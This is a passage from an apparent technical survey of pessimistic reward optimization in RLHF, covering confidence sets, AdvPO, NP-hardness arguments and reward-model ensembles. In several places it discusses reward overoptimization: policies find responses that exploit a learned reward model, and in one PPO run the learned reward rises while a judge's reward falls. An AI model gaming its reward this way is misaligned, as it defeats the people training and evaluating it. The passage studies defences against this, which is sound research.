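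With C as the baseline, always answering C has a lead of zero under every reward. The learner stays with C at any margin because the best fit, which is always in the set, ranks C highest. If C had won only one of its four comparisons, its best-fit reward would be 1.10 below B's and 1.95 below A's, and a greedy learner would answer A. But A's lead over C would have a standard error of 1.18, so its worst case would be −0.40, and the pessimistic learner would still answer C every time. Any move away from C relies on the same four comparisons, so it looks risky even when the evidence favours it.

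| Baseline (original data) | Policy at $\zeta=2$ | Worst-case lead |
|---|---|---|
| Always B | 95% A, 5% C | 0.43 |
| Always A | 100% A | 0 |
| Always C | 100% C | 0 |
| Winning responses in the data (67% A, 30% B, 3% C) | 96% A, 4% C | 0.13 |
| A, B and C equally often | 65% A, 35% C | 0.14 |

In the last row, the learner gives nearly all of B's share to A but leaves C's share unchanged. The sum-to-zero convention would produce the same policy.

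The data therefore have to cover both the baseline and the comparator. The safety property holds even when the baseline is poorly covered, but a guarantee of doing no worse than C is weak if nobody knows how good C is. Poor coverage of the baseline also loosens the single-policy guarantee, which depends on the uncertainty in the comparator's lead over the baseline. When the comparator is the policy that always answers A, the bound on the learner's shortfall is 0.87 with B as the baseline and 4.70 with C.

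### Candidates for the baseline

*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) uses the chosen responses, the winners of the recorded comparisons, as the baseline. This baseline becomes a supervised loss term that trains the policy to imitate those responses. Any one chosen response may have been in only a single comparison, but the objective uses only their average reward, which one can estimate much more precisely from the data. Under the Bradley–Terry model, better responses win more often, so the chosen responses are on average at least as good as the dataset as a whole, and the safety guarantee is correspondingly stronger.

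Zhan and colleagues recommend using as the baseline the distribution that generated one side of the comparisons, including both winning and losing responses. This choice guarantees the density-ratio bound on their coverage coefficient. Estimating the baseline's reward from the recorded responses adds an error of order $\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/N}$, which shrinks at the same rate as the main bound.

A developer can also sample the baseline's responses from a model. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) usually uses a model fine-tuned to reproduce the responses in the dataset. This model can generate new responses to any prompt, and they stay close to the data as long as it imitates the data well.

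The reference policy is a convenient baseline because its KL penalty is zero, so the learned policy's expected reward can't fall below the reference policy's. It is a good choice when the compared responses came from the reference policy. In a dataset like UltraFeedback, they came from other models, so the reference policy may often give responses unlike any in the data. The objective then gives little incentive to move away from those responses, as with C in the last row of the table.

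In *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024) compared their method, AdvPO, with and without a baseline. AdvPO takes the worst case over an ellipsoid of reward weights around the fitted ones. The ellipsoid is bounded in every direction, so AdvPO can run without a baseline. GPT-4 and human labellers compared the two versions' responses. On TL;DR, a summarization dataset, the version with a baseline won 74% of comparisons and lost 17%. On Anthropic's HH dialogue dataset, it won 36.5% and lost 30.5%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the quality of the baseline responses, which are good in TL;DR and uneven in HH. That is plausible, but the datasets differ in other ways, and the researchers didn't vary baseline quality within either one.

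The AdvPO experiments also included a version of PPO with the same baseline responses. PPO maximizes a single fitted reward, so subtracting a baseline doesn't change which policy is best. But AdvPO's margin of wins over losses on TL;DR was 57 points against plain PPO and only 16 against PPO with the baseline responses, so part of the benefit of these responses probably comes from easier training rather than from a better-chosen worst case.

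## Solving the problem exactly when rewards are linear

When rewards are linear in known features, a formula gives the worst reward in an ellipsoidal confidence set. Substituting it reduces the max-min problem to maximizing the estimated value minus a penalty for uncertainty. Zhu and colleagues derived this for preference data and called the method pessimistic maximum likelihood.

They describe each prompt-response pair by a vector $\phi(x,y)$ of $d$ numbers and assume that the true reward is $\theta^*\cdot\phi(x,y)$ for unknown coefficients $\theta^*$. In the running example, one feature can be 1 for A and 0 for the other responses, and a second can be 1 for C and 0 for the others. The two coefficients are then the rewards of A and C, each minus the reward of B.

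### The worst reward in an ellipsoid

A comparison gives information only about the difference between the features of its two responses. The covariance of these differences is

$$\Sigma=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \Delta_i\Delta_i^\top,\qquad \Delta_i=\phi(x_i,y_i^+)-\phi(x_i,y_i^-).$$

Let $\|z\|_M=\sqrt{z^\top M z}$ and $\Sigma_\lambda=\Sigma+\lambda I$. The confidence set is the ellipsoid of all $\theta$ with $\|\theta-\hat\theta\|_{\Sigma_\lambda}\le b$, where $\hat\theta$ is the maximum likelihood estimate. It is narrow in directions where the compared responses often differed and wide in the others. The small number $\lambda$ keeps it bounded in directions where they never differed.

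Zhu and colleagues prove that the ellipsoid contains $\theta^*$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

$$b=C\sqrt{\frac{\kappa^2\,(d+\log(1/\delta))}{N}+\lambda B^2}.$$

Here $B$ is an upper limit on the length of $\theta^*$, $C$ is an unspecified constant, and $\kappa$ is one over the smallest slope of the preference function, as in Zhan and colleagues' bound. The proof shows that the average loss has its minimum near $\theta^*$, because its gradient at $\theta^*$ is pure noise of size about $\sqrt{d/N}$ and it curves upward by at least $\Sigma/\kappa$.

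A policy's expected reward depends only on its mean features. Let $g_\pi=\mathbb E_{x,\,y\sim\pi}[\phi(x,y)]-v$, where $v$ is a baseline vector such as the baseline policy's mean features. Any $\theta$ in the ellipsoid equals $\hat\theta+u$ with $\|u\|_{\Sigma_\lambda}\le b$, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality

$$\theta\cdot g_\pi=\hat\theta\cdot g_\pi+u\cdot g_\pi\ \ge\ \hat\theta\cdot g_\pi-b\,\|g_\pi\|_{\Sigma_\lambda^{-1}}.$$

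The two sides are equal when $u$ points along $-\Sigma_\lambda^{-1}g_\pi$. The worst-case value is therefore

$$\underline V(\pi)=\hat\theta\cdot g_\pi-b\,\|g_\pi\|_{\Sigma_\lambda^{-1}}-\beta\,\mathbb E_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})\big].$$

This formula ignores the limit $B$ on the length of $\theta$. That can only lower the result, so the formula still gives a valid lower bound.

Zhu and colleagues use two responses with features $(1,1)$ and $(1,0)$ to show why $v$ matters. The features differ by $(0,1)$, so comparing the responses gives no information about the first coefficient. With $v=0$, the penalty on the first response grows without limit as $\lambda$ shrinks. With $v=(1,0)$, the shared feature cancels and the norm is at most 1. As a rule of thumb, they suggest setting $v$ to the most common feature vector in the data.

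### The guarantee, and where greedy learning fails

The single-policy guarantee now has an explicit form. If $\theta^*$ is in the ellipsoid, then for any comparator $\pi^*$

$$J(r^*,\pi^*)-J(r^*,\hat\pi)\ \le\ 2b\,\|g_{\pi^*}\|_{\Sigma_\lambda^{-1}}.$$

The norm measures coverage in feature space, so a response that never appears in the data can still be well covered if its features are a combination of the features of responses that do.

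Zhu and colleagues also prove that, for suitable features and large enough $N$, every learner falls short by at least order $\Lambda\sqrt{d/N}$ on some problem where this norm is at most $\Lambda$. So no method can beat pessimistic maximum likelihood by more than a constant factor in the worst case, but that constant includes $\kappa$, which grows exponentially with the range of rewards.

The bound is weak at the size of a language model. Lee, Sun and Liu (2024), in *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, put the last layer of InstructGPT's reward model at 4,096 units. With that many features, 100,000 comparisons and reward gaps of at most 1, $\kappa\sqrt{d/N}$ is already about 1, before multiplying by $C$ or by the norm. (Lee and colleagues reduce the effective number of coefficients for rewards that also depend on the user, by assuming that the matrix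 of coefficients has low rank.)

Zhu and colleagues prove a guarantee of the same form for rankings of several responses, whether one fits the probability of the whole ranking or, as Ouyang and colleagues did, splits the ranking into pairs. Here $N$ is the number of rankings, not pairs, because the 36 pairs from a ranking of nine responses aren't independent. Fitting the whole ranking is more accurate in large samples.

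Greedy maximum likelihood has no such guarantee. In Zhu and colleagues' four-response problem, its expected shortfall is at least 0.1 at every sample size above one, while the pessimistic policy's shortfall shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$. They simulated the problem 100 times at each sample size, using 10 to 500 comparisons. The estimate $\hat\theta$ converged to $\theta^*$ in the $\Sigma$ norm, but the greedy policy continued to perform poorly.

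A variant of the running example shows how both can happen. Suppose A is 0.85 better than B, and C is as good as B. Judges keep comparing A with B but compare C with B only four times. With probability 5/16, C wins at least three of these comparisons, and the greedy learner then picks C and loses 0.85. Its expected loss stays near 0.27 however often judges compare A with B. C's share of the data shrinks, so the error in C's estimated reward gets less and less weight in the $\Sigma$ norm. A pessimistic learner's penalty on A also shrinks, but its penalty on C does not, so with a large enough radius it eventually picks A.

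### Why the best policy can randomize

What remains is to maximize $\underline V$ over policies. The mean features are linear in the policy's probabilities, and both the norm and the KL divergence are convex, so $\underline V$ is concave. Every local maximum is then a global one, and a standard convex solver can find it when the list of responses is short. (An optimistic learner adds the norm instead of subtracting it, which makes the maximization much harder.)

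Zhu and colleagues consider only policies that give one fixed response to each prompt. Allowing policies to choose responses at random makes the set of policies convex, as the argument requires, and can also raise the worst-case value. The running example shows this increase with B as the baseline, no KL penalty and a radius that is still two standard errors ($\zeta=2$).

| Policy | Best-fit lead over B | Penalty | Worst-case lead |
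|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.85 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| Always C | 1.10 | 2.31 | −1.21 |
| 95% A, 5% C | 0.86 | 0.43 | 0.43 |

Each policy has its own worst reward. For the policy that always answers A, the worst reward gives A 0.41 and keeps C at its best fit of 1.10, so the learner gains by moving a little probability to C. For the policy that always answers C, the worst reward gives C −1.21 and keeps A at 0.85, so the learner gains by moving probability back to A. When the policy answers C about 5% of the time, the worst reward gives both responses 0.43, and the learner gains nothing by moving probability in either direction.

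Under the max-min objective, a mixture of A and C can beat both of them because the errors in their estimates are independent and partly cancel in the average. With a single fixed reward, a mixture can never beat its best component.

The KL penalty also favors mixing. With this penalty, the best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{\tilde r/\beta}$, where $\tilde r$ is the worst reward for that policy. If we knew $\tilde r$ in advance, ordinary RLHF on it would give the max-min policy.

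### One penalty on the policy or one on each response

The penalty in $\underline V$ applies to the policy as a whole. A simpler method penalizes each response separately. By Jensen's inequality,

$$\big\|\mathbb E[\phi(x,y)-v]\big\|_{\Sigma_\lambda^{-1}}\ \le\ \mathbb E\,\big\|\phi(x,y)-v\big\|_{\Sigma_\lambda^{-1}},$$

so at the same radius the response-level penalty is at least as pessimistic. Its advantage is that it gives an ordinary modified reward, $\hat r(x,y)-b\,\|\phi(x,y)-v\|_{\Sigma_\lambda^{-1}}$, which stays the same as the policy changes. Any reinforcement learning algorithm can maximize it. In the example, it amounts to giving A and C separate intervals, so hedging with C no longer pays.

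The gap can be far larger over many prompts. Suppose a policy's responses are distributed like the winners in the data and the baseline's like the losers. The policy-level norm is then at most 1, whatever the number of features $d$, because $\Sigma$ is at least as large as the outer product of the mean difference with itself. If we instead compute a norm for each winner relative to its loser, the squared norms average $d$ (when $\Sigma$ is invertible and $\lambda$ is negligible). With 4,096 features, a typical response-level norm is about 64.

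This doesn't settle the matter in favour of the policy-level penalty, because the two penalties need not use the same radius. Li and colleagues study a family of sets for learners that observe noisy numerical rewards:

$$\Theta_p=\Big\{\theta:\ \big\|\Sigma^{1/2}(\theta-\hat\theta)\big\|_p\le d^{1/p}\sqrt{2\log(d/\delta)/N}\Big\}.$$

Here $\hat\theta$ is the least-squares estimate and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the features themselves, since there are no pairs. Setting $p=2$ gives an ellipsoid, and $p=\infty$ gives a separate interval for each coordinate of $\Sigma^{1/2}\theta$. The learner's shortfall is at most

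$$d^{1/p}\sqrt{\frac{8\log(d/\delta)}{N}}\ \Big\|\Sigma^{-1/2}\,\mathbb E_x\big[\phi(x,\pi^*(x))\big]\Big\|_q,\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1.$$

The radius grows like $\sqrt d$ for the ellipsoid but only logarithmically in $d$ for the intervals. If there are 100 equally common prompts with ten responses each, and every response is equally frequent in the data and has its own coefficient, the bound for $p=\infty$ is about 3.2 times smaller than the bound for $p=2$, because the comparator uses only one response in ten.

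When every response has its own coefficient, the $p=\infty$ rule is exactly a response-level penalty. Li and colleagues also prove that this rule is near-optimal for every $q$ in the coverage measure at once, which is not true of any rule with finite $p$.

### Treating a neural reward model as linear in its last layer

A neural reward model usually ends in a linear layer that turns a vector of activations $e(x,y)$ into a score. AdvPO, the method of Zhang and colleagues, freezes these activations after training and treats them as the features. Only the final weights are then uncertain, and the inner minimum again has a formula. Training maximizes the modified reward

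$$\tilde r(x,y)=\hat r(x,y)-b\,\frac{e(x,y)^\top M^{-1}g_\pi}{\|g_\pi\|_{M^{-1}}},$$

where $g_\pi$ is the gap in mean activations between the policy's responses and the baseline's, and $M$ summarizes the activations in the preference data. A response loses reward if its activations point in the direction in which the policy has already moved away from the baseline, and it gains reward if they point the other way. The adjustment changes as the policy does. It is cheap, though, because one can compute $M^{-1}$ in advance and needs no further reward models.

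Theory gives no usable radius here either. Zhang and colleagues tried 1, 5, 10 and 15 for $b^2$ and chose the value that kept uncertainty stable late in training and gave the highest reward on held-out prompts. The probability that the resulting set contains the true reward is unknown.

The first test of AdvPO used a 13-billion-parameter reward model as a simulated judge, with its labels corrupted in 30% of pairs. The policy and the learned reward model each had 7 billion parameters. Under ordinary PPO without a KL penalty, the learned reward kept rising while the judge's reward rose and then fell. AdvPO kept the judge's reward high. The last-layer uncertainty grew with the gap between the two rewards. On TL;DR, disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter reward models tracked this gap less reliably.

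Zhang and colleagues then trained on human preferences and compared responses to 200 HH prompts and 100 TL;DR prompts. GPT-4 judged each pair in both orders, and three people voted when its verdicts conflicted or it rated the pair a tie.

| AdvPO against | HH: win / lose (%) | TL;DR: win / lose (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31.0 / 20.0 | 75 / 18 |
| Response-level penalty, same uncertainty estimate | 36.0 / 24.5 | 67 / 30 |
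| Response-level penalty, three 3B reward models | 43.0 / 30.5 | 77 / 20 |

The experiments don't show whether the policy-level or the response-level penalty is better. The second row seems to favour the policy-level penalty, but AdvPO also used baseline responses, and the response-level version apparently did not. On TL;DR, AdvPO beat its own baseline-free version by 57 points, the same as its margin over PPO and more than its 37-point margin over the response-level version, which suggests that without a baseline, the policy-level penalty did no better than PPO and worse than the response-level penalty. On HH, the same indirect comparison slightly favours the policy-level penalty. These margins are also uncertain, with standard errors of roughly 5 points on HH and 8 on TL;DR.

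### Counting responses instead of differences

AdvPO's matrix $M$ sums $e\,e^\top$ over individual responses, whereas Zhu and colleagues' $\Sigma$ uses differences within pairs. This matters because preferences depend only on those differences. Suppose the two responses in every recorded pair were equally long, but lengths varied from prompt to prompt. The judgements would contain no information about the value of length, yet length would count as well covered under $M$. A policy could write much longer responses than the baseline and incur little penalty. Subtracting the baseline doesn't prevent this, because it removes only what the policy's responses share with the baseline's.

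The same issue affects a method that started from a different idea. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, train a reward model with an *information bottleneck*. It compresses each response into a vector $h$ that should predict preferences and retain little else about the text. They noticed that responses GPT-4 had flagged as exploiting the reward model lay far from the typical responses of the supervised model, the one from before reinforcement learning. So they subtract from the reward a multiple of the Mahalanobis distance

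$$\sqrt{(h-\mu)^\top S^{-1}(h-\mu)},$$

where $\mu$ and $S$ are the mean and covariance of $h$ over the supervised model's responses.

Miao and colleagues then derive this penalty from pessimism with linear rewards. If the two responses in each pair are drawn independently from the supervised model and $h$ has mean zero, the covariance of the differences in $h$ is $2S$, so the ellipsoid's norm is proportional to the Mahalanobis distance.

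They call the two methods equivalent, which is too strong, because their derivation moves the minimum inside the expectation. Every response then gets its own worst reward, and the result is the response-level penalty. Two responses to the same prompt are also not independent. Variation between prompts adds to $S$ but cancels in the differences between responses, so $S$ overstates coverage, as AdvPO's $M$ does. The distance from typical responses doesn't shrink as judges make more comparisons, so the developer has to lower the weight on that distance by hand.

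The penalty still helped in practice. GPT-4 judged 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. Models trained with the penalty beat models trained on the same reward model without it by 15 to 23 points on two harmlessness datasets and by 1 to 13 points on two more general ones. They beat models trained with the usual KL penalty by 34 to 44 points on Anthropic's helpfulness prompts, but by only 4 to 6 points on Anthropic's harmlessness prompts.

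### What freezing the features leaves out

In ordinary reward modelling, training changes the features along with the final weights. An ellipsoid over the final weights covers only uncertainty about how to weigh the features this network learned. Suppose the network gives nearly the same activations to a correct answer and a fluent wrong one. Every reward in the set then scores them almost equally, and a larger radius doesn't help. Another network might fit the preferences just as well and separate the two answers, but its reward isn't in the set.

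Zhang and colleagues defend the approximation by citing experiments in which retraining only the last layer made a network much more robust to spurious correlations. Those results suggest that learned features often contain the necessary information, but they don't show that this holds for the unusual responses a policy finds while maximizing a reward.

The theory has the same gap. AdvPO's error bound assumes an infinitely wide network and includes a constant that the penalty leaves out. Zhu and colleagues extend their analysis to smooth nonlinear rewards, but their error bound then has a term that depends on the reward's curvature in its parameters and doesn't vanish as $N$ grows. They leave open how to remove this term and how to build a valid confidence set while the features are still changing.

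## Why the exact problem is intractable for general reward classes

AdvPO has a formula for the worst reward because it freezes the network's features. If the features can also change, the formula no longer applies and the learner has to search for the worst reward numerically. This search is non-convex in the network's weights, has to stay inside a level set of the training loss, and has to be repeated for each new policy.

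### Searching over a network's rewards

The non-convexity comes from the reward network, not from the max-min problem. If a reward is a list of numbers, one per response, a policy's value is linear in that list and the likelihood loss is convex, a property that Cen and colleagues use in their analysis. The plausible set is then convex, so finding the worst reward is a standard convex problem.

However, a network's scores are not linear in its weights. For example, swapping two hidden units gives a second set of weights with the same scores, but averaging the two sets usually gives a different reward that fits worse. Gradient descent can therefore stop at a reward that isn't the worst one, which makes the computed value too high and the learner less pessimistic than its margin suggests.

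The constraint $\ell(r)\le\ell(\hat r)+\zeta$ is also hard to check. An exact check takes a pass over every comparison and requires the lowest achievable loss, which training a network isn't guaranteed to find. The margin is tiny relative to the total loss, so estimates from a batch can be too noisy to replace the full pass. With 100,000 comparisons and an average loss of 0.5, a margin of 10 lets the average rise by only 0.0001. If individual losses have a standard deviation of 0.5, a random batch of 1,000 comparisons estimates the average with a standard error of about 0.016. Scoring both rewards on the same batch reduces this noise but doesn't remove it.

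Finally, the worst reward depends on the policy, as it did for A and C in the running example, so an exact method would have to recompute it at every policy update.

This last difficulty multiplies the computation but doesn't make the problem hard by itself. When only the rewards are uncertain, the worst-case value is concave in the policy's probabilities. So for a short list of responses, a solver that could find the worst reward for any policy would need to do so only a moderate number of times.

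### What papers mean by "intractable"

These are reasons to expect the problem to be hard, and papers often call it intractable on these grounds alone. Kang and Oh, explaining why they want a different method, call constrained optimization over general reward classes intractable, including FREEHAND's nested search over policies, rewards and transitions. They cite the structure of the problem rather than a hardness theorem. Nesting alone doesn't make a problem hard, since the linear problem is nested in the same way and its inner minimum has a formula.

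*Neural Network Approximation for Pessimistic Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls a max-min problem like ATAC's intractable for an unrelated reason. The problem's objective is an average over the true data distribution, which nobody can access. Averaging over the recorded data instead removes this obstacle, but the resulting optimization may still be hard.

### A reduction from satisfiability

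A short argument proves that the exact problem is hard for some reward classes. The argument uses *satisfiability*, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to $n$ variables makes a given logic formula $F$ true. Satisfiability is in NP, the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers one can check in polynomial time. It is also *NP-hard*, meaning that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP.

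Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, D, E and U. Judges have often compared D with E but have never seen U. Let $F(z)=1$ if the truth assignment $z$ makes a given Boolean formula true, and $F(z)=0$ otherwise. The reward class has one reward $r_z$ for each $z$.

| Response | In the data? | Reward under $r_z$ |
|---|---|---|
| D | Yes | 0 |
| E | Yes | −1 |
| U | No | $\tfrac12-F(z)$ |

Every $r_z$ gives the same scores to D and E, so all of them fit the data equally well and belong to the confidence set at any margin. With D as the baseline and no KL penalty, if some assignment satisfies $F$, the worst-case value of U is −1/2 and the max-min policy always answers D. If no assignment satisfies $F$, U has value 1/2 under every reward and the policy always answers U. Computing the policy therefore decides whether $F$ is satisfiable, so it is NP-hard.

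For example, the formula "($z_1$ or $z_2$) and (not $z_1$ or $z_2$)" is satisfied when $z_2$ is true, so the learner has to answer D. If we add the condition "and not $z_2$", no assignment works, and the learner has to answer U even though the preference data are the same. With two variables, one can check all four assignments by hand, but with 100 variables there are about $10^{30}$.

An approximate solution doesn't help much. If a policy's worst-case value is less than 1/4 below the optimum, the policy answers U less than half the time when $F$ is satisfiable and more than half the time when it isn't. A KL penalty doesn't remove the difficulty either. If the reference policy answers D and U equally often and $\beta=1$, the max-min policy answers U 38% of the time when $F$ is satisfiable and 62% of the time when it isn't.

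The example is statistically easy because the true reward is in the class and the class contains at most two distinct rewards, one with U at 1/2 and one with U at −1/2. The hard part is finding out whether the second one exists. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (2026) separates building a confidence set from making a decision with it, and in this example the set is trivial to describe, so all of the difficulty is in the decision.

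A network can represent this class if its trainable weights, restricted to 0 and 1, supply $z$ and its fixed layers evaluate $F$. The reduction rules out a fast algorithm that works for every reward class, but this network is artificial, so the reduction doesn't show that the problem is hard for the networks developers train.

### What a fitting routine can and can't do

The reduction also limits what one can do with a *likelihood oracle*, a subroutine that returns a best-fitting reward. Every assignment fits the recorded data equally well, so the oracle can return the all-false assignment every time, which is trivial to implement. A polynomial-time method that solved the max-min problem by calling this oracle on the recorded data would therefore also decide satisfiability in polynomial time.

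An oracle that accepts other data is more powerful. Suppose we add one invented record in which D beats U. The loss on that record is 0.47 if U is worth −1/2 and 0.97 if U is worth 1/2, so the best fit is now a satisfying assignment whenever one exists, and a single call decides $F$. But fitting this enlarged dataset is NP-hard for this class, so assuming an oracle for arbitrary data means assuming that the hard problem is already solved. How easily a model fits the real comparisons gives no indication of how easily it would fit them together with a record that favors a low score for U.

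*On the Hardness of Bandit Learning* (Brukhim, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2025) constructs a class of reward functions where fitting is easy on any data that some function in the class could have produced. The learner is a *bandit*, which chooses actions and observes their rewards, here without noise. A special action has a reward between 1/4 and 1/2 whose digits encode a logic formula. If the formula is satisfiable, the reward of the action corresponding to its first satisfying assignment can reveal which action earns 1. All other actions earn nothing, and in some of the class's reward functions only the special action earns anything.

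The learner can identify the best action with two queries by querying the special action, solving the formula and then querying the satisfying assignment. But Brukhim and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time learner succeeds on every such class unless RP = NP, where RP is a class of problems that fast randomized algorithms can solve. There are $2^n$ possible assignments, so a fast learner has almost no chance of guessing the right one and has to solve the formula. The problem is hard even though fitting a reward function, predicting rewards online and maximizing a given reward function all take roughly $n^2$ steps.

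So fast routines for all three tasks don't guarantee a fast learner. But the theorem concerns active querying and doesn't carry over to offline pessimism. If the data contain only the special action's reward, a reward function that gives zero to every other action always fits the data, so the max-min choice is the special action.

### Hardness from uncertain transitions

Other hardness results concern robust decision processes, in which the learner doesn't know exactly how actions change the state. For example, the baseline problem that Petrik and colleagues study, where only the transitions are uncertain, is NP-hard. They prove that even finding the worst transition model for one fixed policy is NP-hard, although each state-action pair has its own error limit.

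Subtracting the baseline makes this problem hard because the adversary needs a single transition model that lowers the learner's return while keeping the baseline's high, and both returns depend on the transitions in a complicated way. Uncertain rewards don't cause this difficulty when the transitions are known, because both returns are then linear in the reward, and so is their difference.

Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs*, show that the search over policies can be hard even when finding the worst case is easy. They study a finite list of transition models, so one can find the worst model for any policy by trying each one. Finding a nearly optimal policy is still NP-hard. With a discount factor of 0.9, total costs range from 0 to 10, and the problem is NP-hard for any error tolerance below about 3.6. They also show that the problem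 remains NP-hard when each state and action has its own set of possible transitions and there is a finite list of possible cost functions.

Kitamura and coauthors also correct earlier claims, including some from Kitamura's own work, that a gradient method always finds a nearly optimal policy. Their counterexample has three states, two actions and two transition models. Always taking one action has a worst-case cost of 0.505, while always taking the other has a worst-case cost of 0.1. Every small change to the worse policy raises its worst-case cost, so a gradient method that starts there with small steps stays nearby.

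The gradient method avoids this trap when only the costs are uncertain. Kitamura and colleagues prove that, if every state has some chance of being the starting state, the method gets within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy after a number of updates of order $1/\varepsilon^4$. Each update requires the worst cost function, and the method stores a separate probability for every state and action, which is impossible for a language model. But the result agrees with the concavity argument for rewards. A language model's transitions are known, so neither these NP-hardness results nor Petrik and colleagues' apply to it directly. The satisfiability reduction does concern rewards, and its hardness comes from the search for the worst reward.

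### Lower bounds that lost their support in October 2026

NP-hardness rules out polynomial-time algorithms only if P and NP differ, a question that was still open when the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote *Another Step Towards Optiland* in November 2026. Some papers make a stronger assumption, the *Exponential Time Hypothesis* (ETH), which holds that 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a formula made of three-variable clauses can be satisfied, takes time at least $2^{cn}$ for some constant $c>0$, where $n$ is the number of variables in the formula.

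In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted the hypothesis. Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the new algorithm's running time as a polynomial factor times $2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$. This grows more slowly than any $2^{cn}$ but much faster than any polynomial, so NP-hardness results are unaffected. Fortnow adds that bounds derived from the hypothesis may still be true, but their proofs no longer hold.

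Karimi and Tan (2025), in *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial $q^{\pi}$-Realizability*, study learners that assume the long-run value of each action is linear in known features for every policy in a given set. For one set of deterministic policies, they prove that finding a policy within 0.05 of the set's best is NP-hard, and this result still stands. For a set of randomized policies, they use a version of ETH for randomized algorithms to derive a lower bound that is nearly exponential in the cube root of the number of features. The new algorithm refutes that version as well, so the bound no longer has support. Neither result concerns confidence sets of rewards.

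The refutation doesn't make the max-min problem easier in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the version with the stated running time is still an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store.

### The objective can be harder than its guarantee

A learner doesn't need the exact max-min policy to get a single-policy guarantee. Li and colleagues write the argument for any estimate $\hat V$ that never exceeds the true value $V$. If $\hat\pi$ maximizes $\hat V$, then for any comparator $\pi^*$

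$$V(\pi^*)-V(\hat\pi)\ \le\ V(\pi^*)-\hat V(\pi^*).$$

The exact worst case is one such estimate. A looser estimate also works if it is close to the comparator's true value, but it must not be too high. An incomplete search for the worst reward doesn't qualify because it can miss that reward and overestimate the value.

In the satisfiability example, U is worth at least −1/2 for every formula. A learner can use −1/2 as its estimate for U without examining $F$, and it then answers D. It does as well as the policy that always answers D, which the data cover. It may do 1/2 worse than the policy that always answers U, but U never appears in the data, so a guarantee based on density ratios does not bound this gap.

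Petrik and colleagues prove a similar result for uncertain transitions. A method based on the ordinary robust problem, which can be solved in polynomial time, returns a policy no worse than the baseline. Its bound depends on the model's errors along the best policy's path rather than the largest error anywhere. Kang and Oh get a sample-complexity bound for preference data without constructing a confidence set.

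However, one form of the guarantee is no easier to achieve. The bound for the exact max-min policy used the width of the confidence set at the comparator, and in the example that width depends on whether $F$ is satisfiable. If $F$ is unsatisfiable, every reward in the set gives U the same value, so the width is zero and the learner must match the policy that always answers U. If $F$ is satisfiable, U may be worth −1/2, and the learner must match the policy that always answers D. A learner that always met this bound would have to decide satisfiability, so for this class the bound is as hard to achieve as the max-min objective itself.

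## Replacing the set with a few trained reward models

The simplest way to avoid searching for the worst plausible reward is to train $K$ reward models and use the worst of them. The max-min problem becomes

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{k\le K}\ V(r_k,\pi).$$

The worst model for a policy is the one that gives it the smallest average lead over the baseline. Finding it means scoring samples from the policy and the baseline with all $K$ models, which takes $K$ evaluations instead of a non-convex search.

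A short list of reward models can miss the worst reward and so overstate the policy's worst-case value. The minimum over the list is still a valid lower bound on the policy's lead under the true reward $r^*$ if $r^*$ is on the list. Because the lead is linear in the reward, the bound also holds if $r^*$ is a weighted average of the listed models.

The models also have to differ. In the running example, where A beat B in 70 of 100 comparisons and C beat B in 3 of 4, the loss has a single minimum, so retraining with a new random seed gives the same gaps of 0.85 and 1.10. The worst of any number of such models still favours C. Neural networks vary with the seed, but this variation need not match the uncertainty in the data. Even if each model had an independent normal error with a standard deviation equal to the standard error, the lowest of five scores would be only 1.16 standard errors below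 the mean on average. Reaching the two standard errors that correspond to $\zeta=2$ would take about 27 models.

### One worst model per policy or per response

One can take the minimum once for the whole policy, as above, or separately for each response. Suppose the list has two models:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Model 2 | 0.9 | 0 | −1.2 |
| Lower score for each response | 0.4 | 0 | −1.2 |

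With B as the baseline and no KL penalty, the whole-policy version answers C 18% of the time and A otherwise, for a lead of 0.53 under both models. The response-level version always answers A. Over the full ellipsoid with $\zeta=2$, the mixture's worst-case lead is 0.35, compared with 0.41 for always answering A, so hedging looked better on the short list than it does over the full set. The response-level minimum is never higher than the whole-policy minimum, which partly compensates for using a short list.

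Like the response-level penalty for linear rewards, the response-level minimum works with any reinforcement learning algorithm. But all the models must use the same convention for the arbitrary constant $c(x)$, as *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) points out. The paper adds a small penalty during reward training that pushes the two scores in each pair to sum to zero. The whole-policy version doesn't need a shared convention, because subtracting the baseline's reward cancels $c(x)$.

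Coste, Anwar and colleagues introduced three response-level rules in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023): the mean score, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* connects them through a soft minimum,

$$\tilde r(x,y)=-\tau\log\Big(\frac1K\sum_k e^{-r_k(x,y)/\tau}\Big),$$

which approaches the mean when $\tau$ is large and the minimum when $\tau$ is small. If eight of ten models score a response 1 and two score it −1, the mean is 0.6 and the soft minimum at $\tau=1$ is 0.18. The variance rule, with weight $1/(2\tau)$, is a good approximation only for large $\tau$. At $\tau=0.1$ it gives about −3, far below every model's score.

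### Distilling a policy from the list

Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, study the whole-policy problem with the reference policy as the baseline. They replace reinforcement learning with a regression called distillation:

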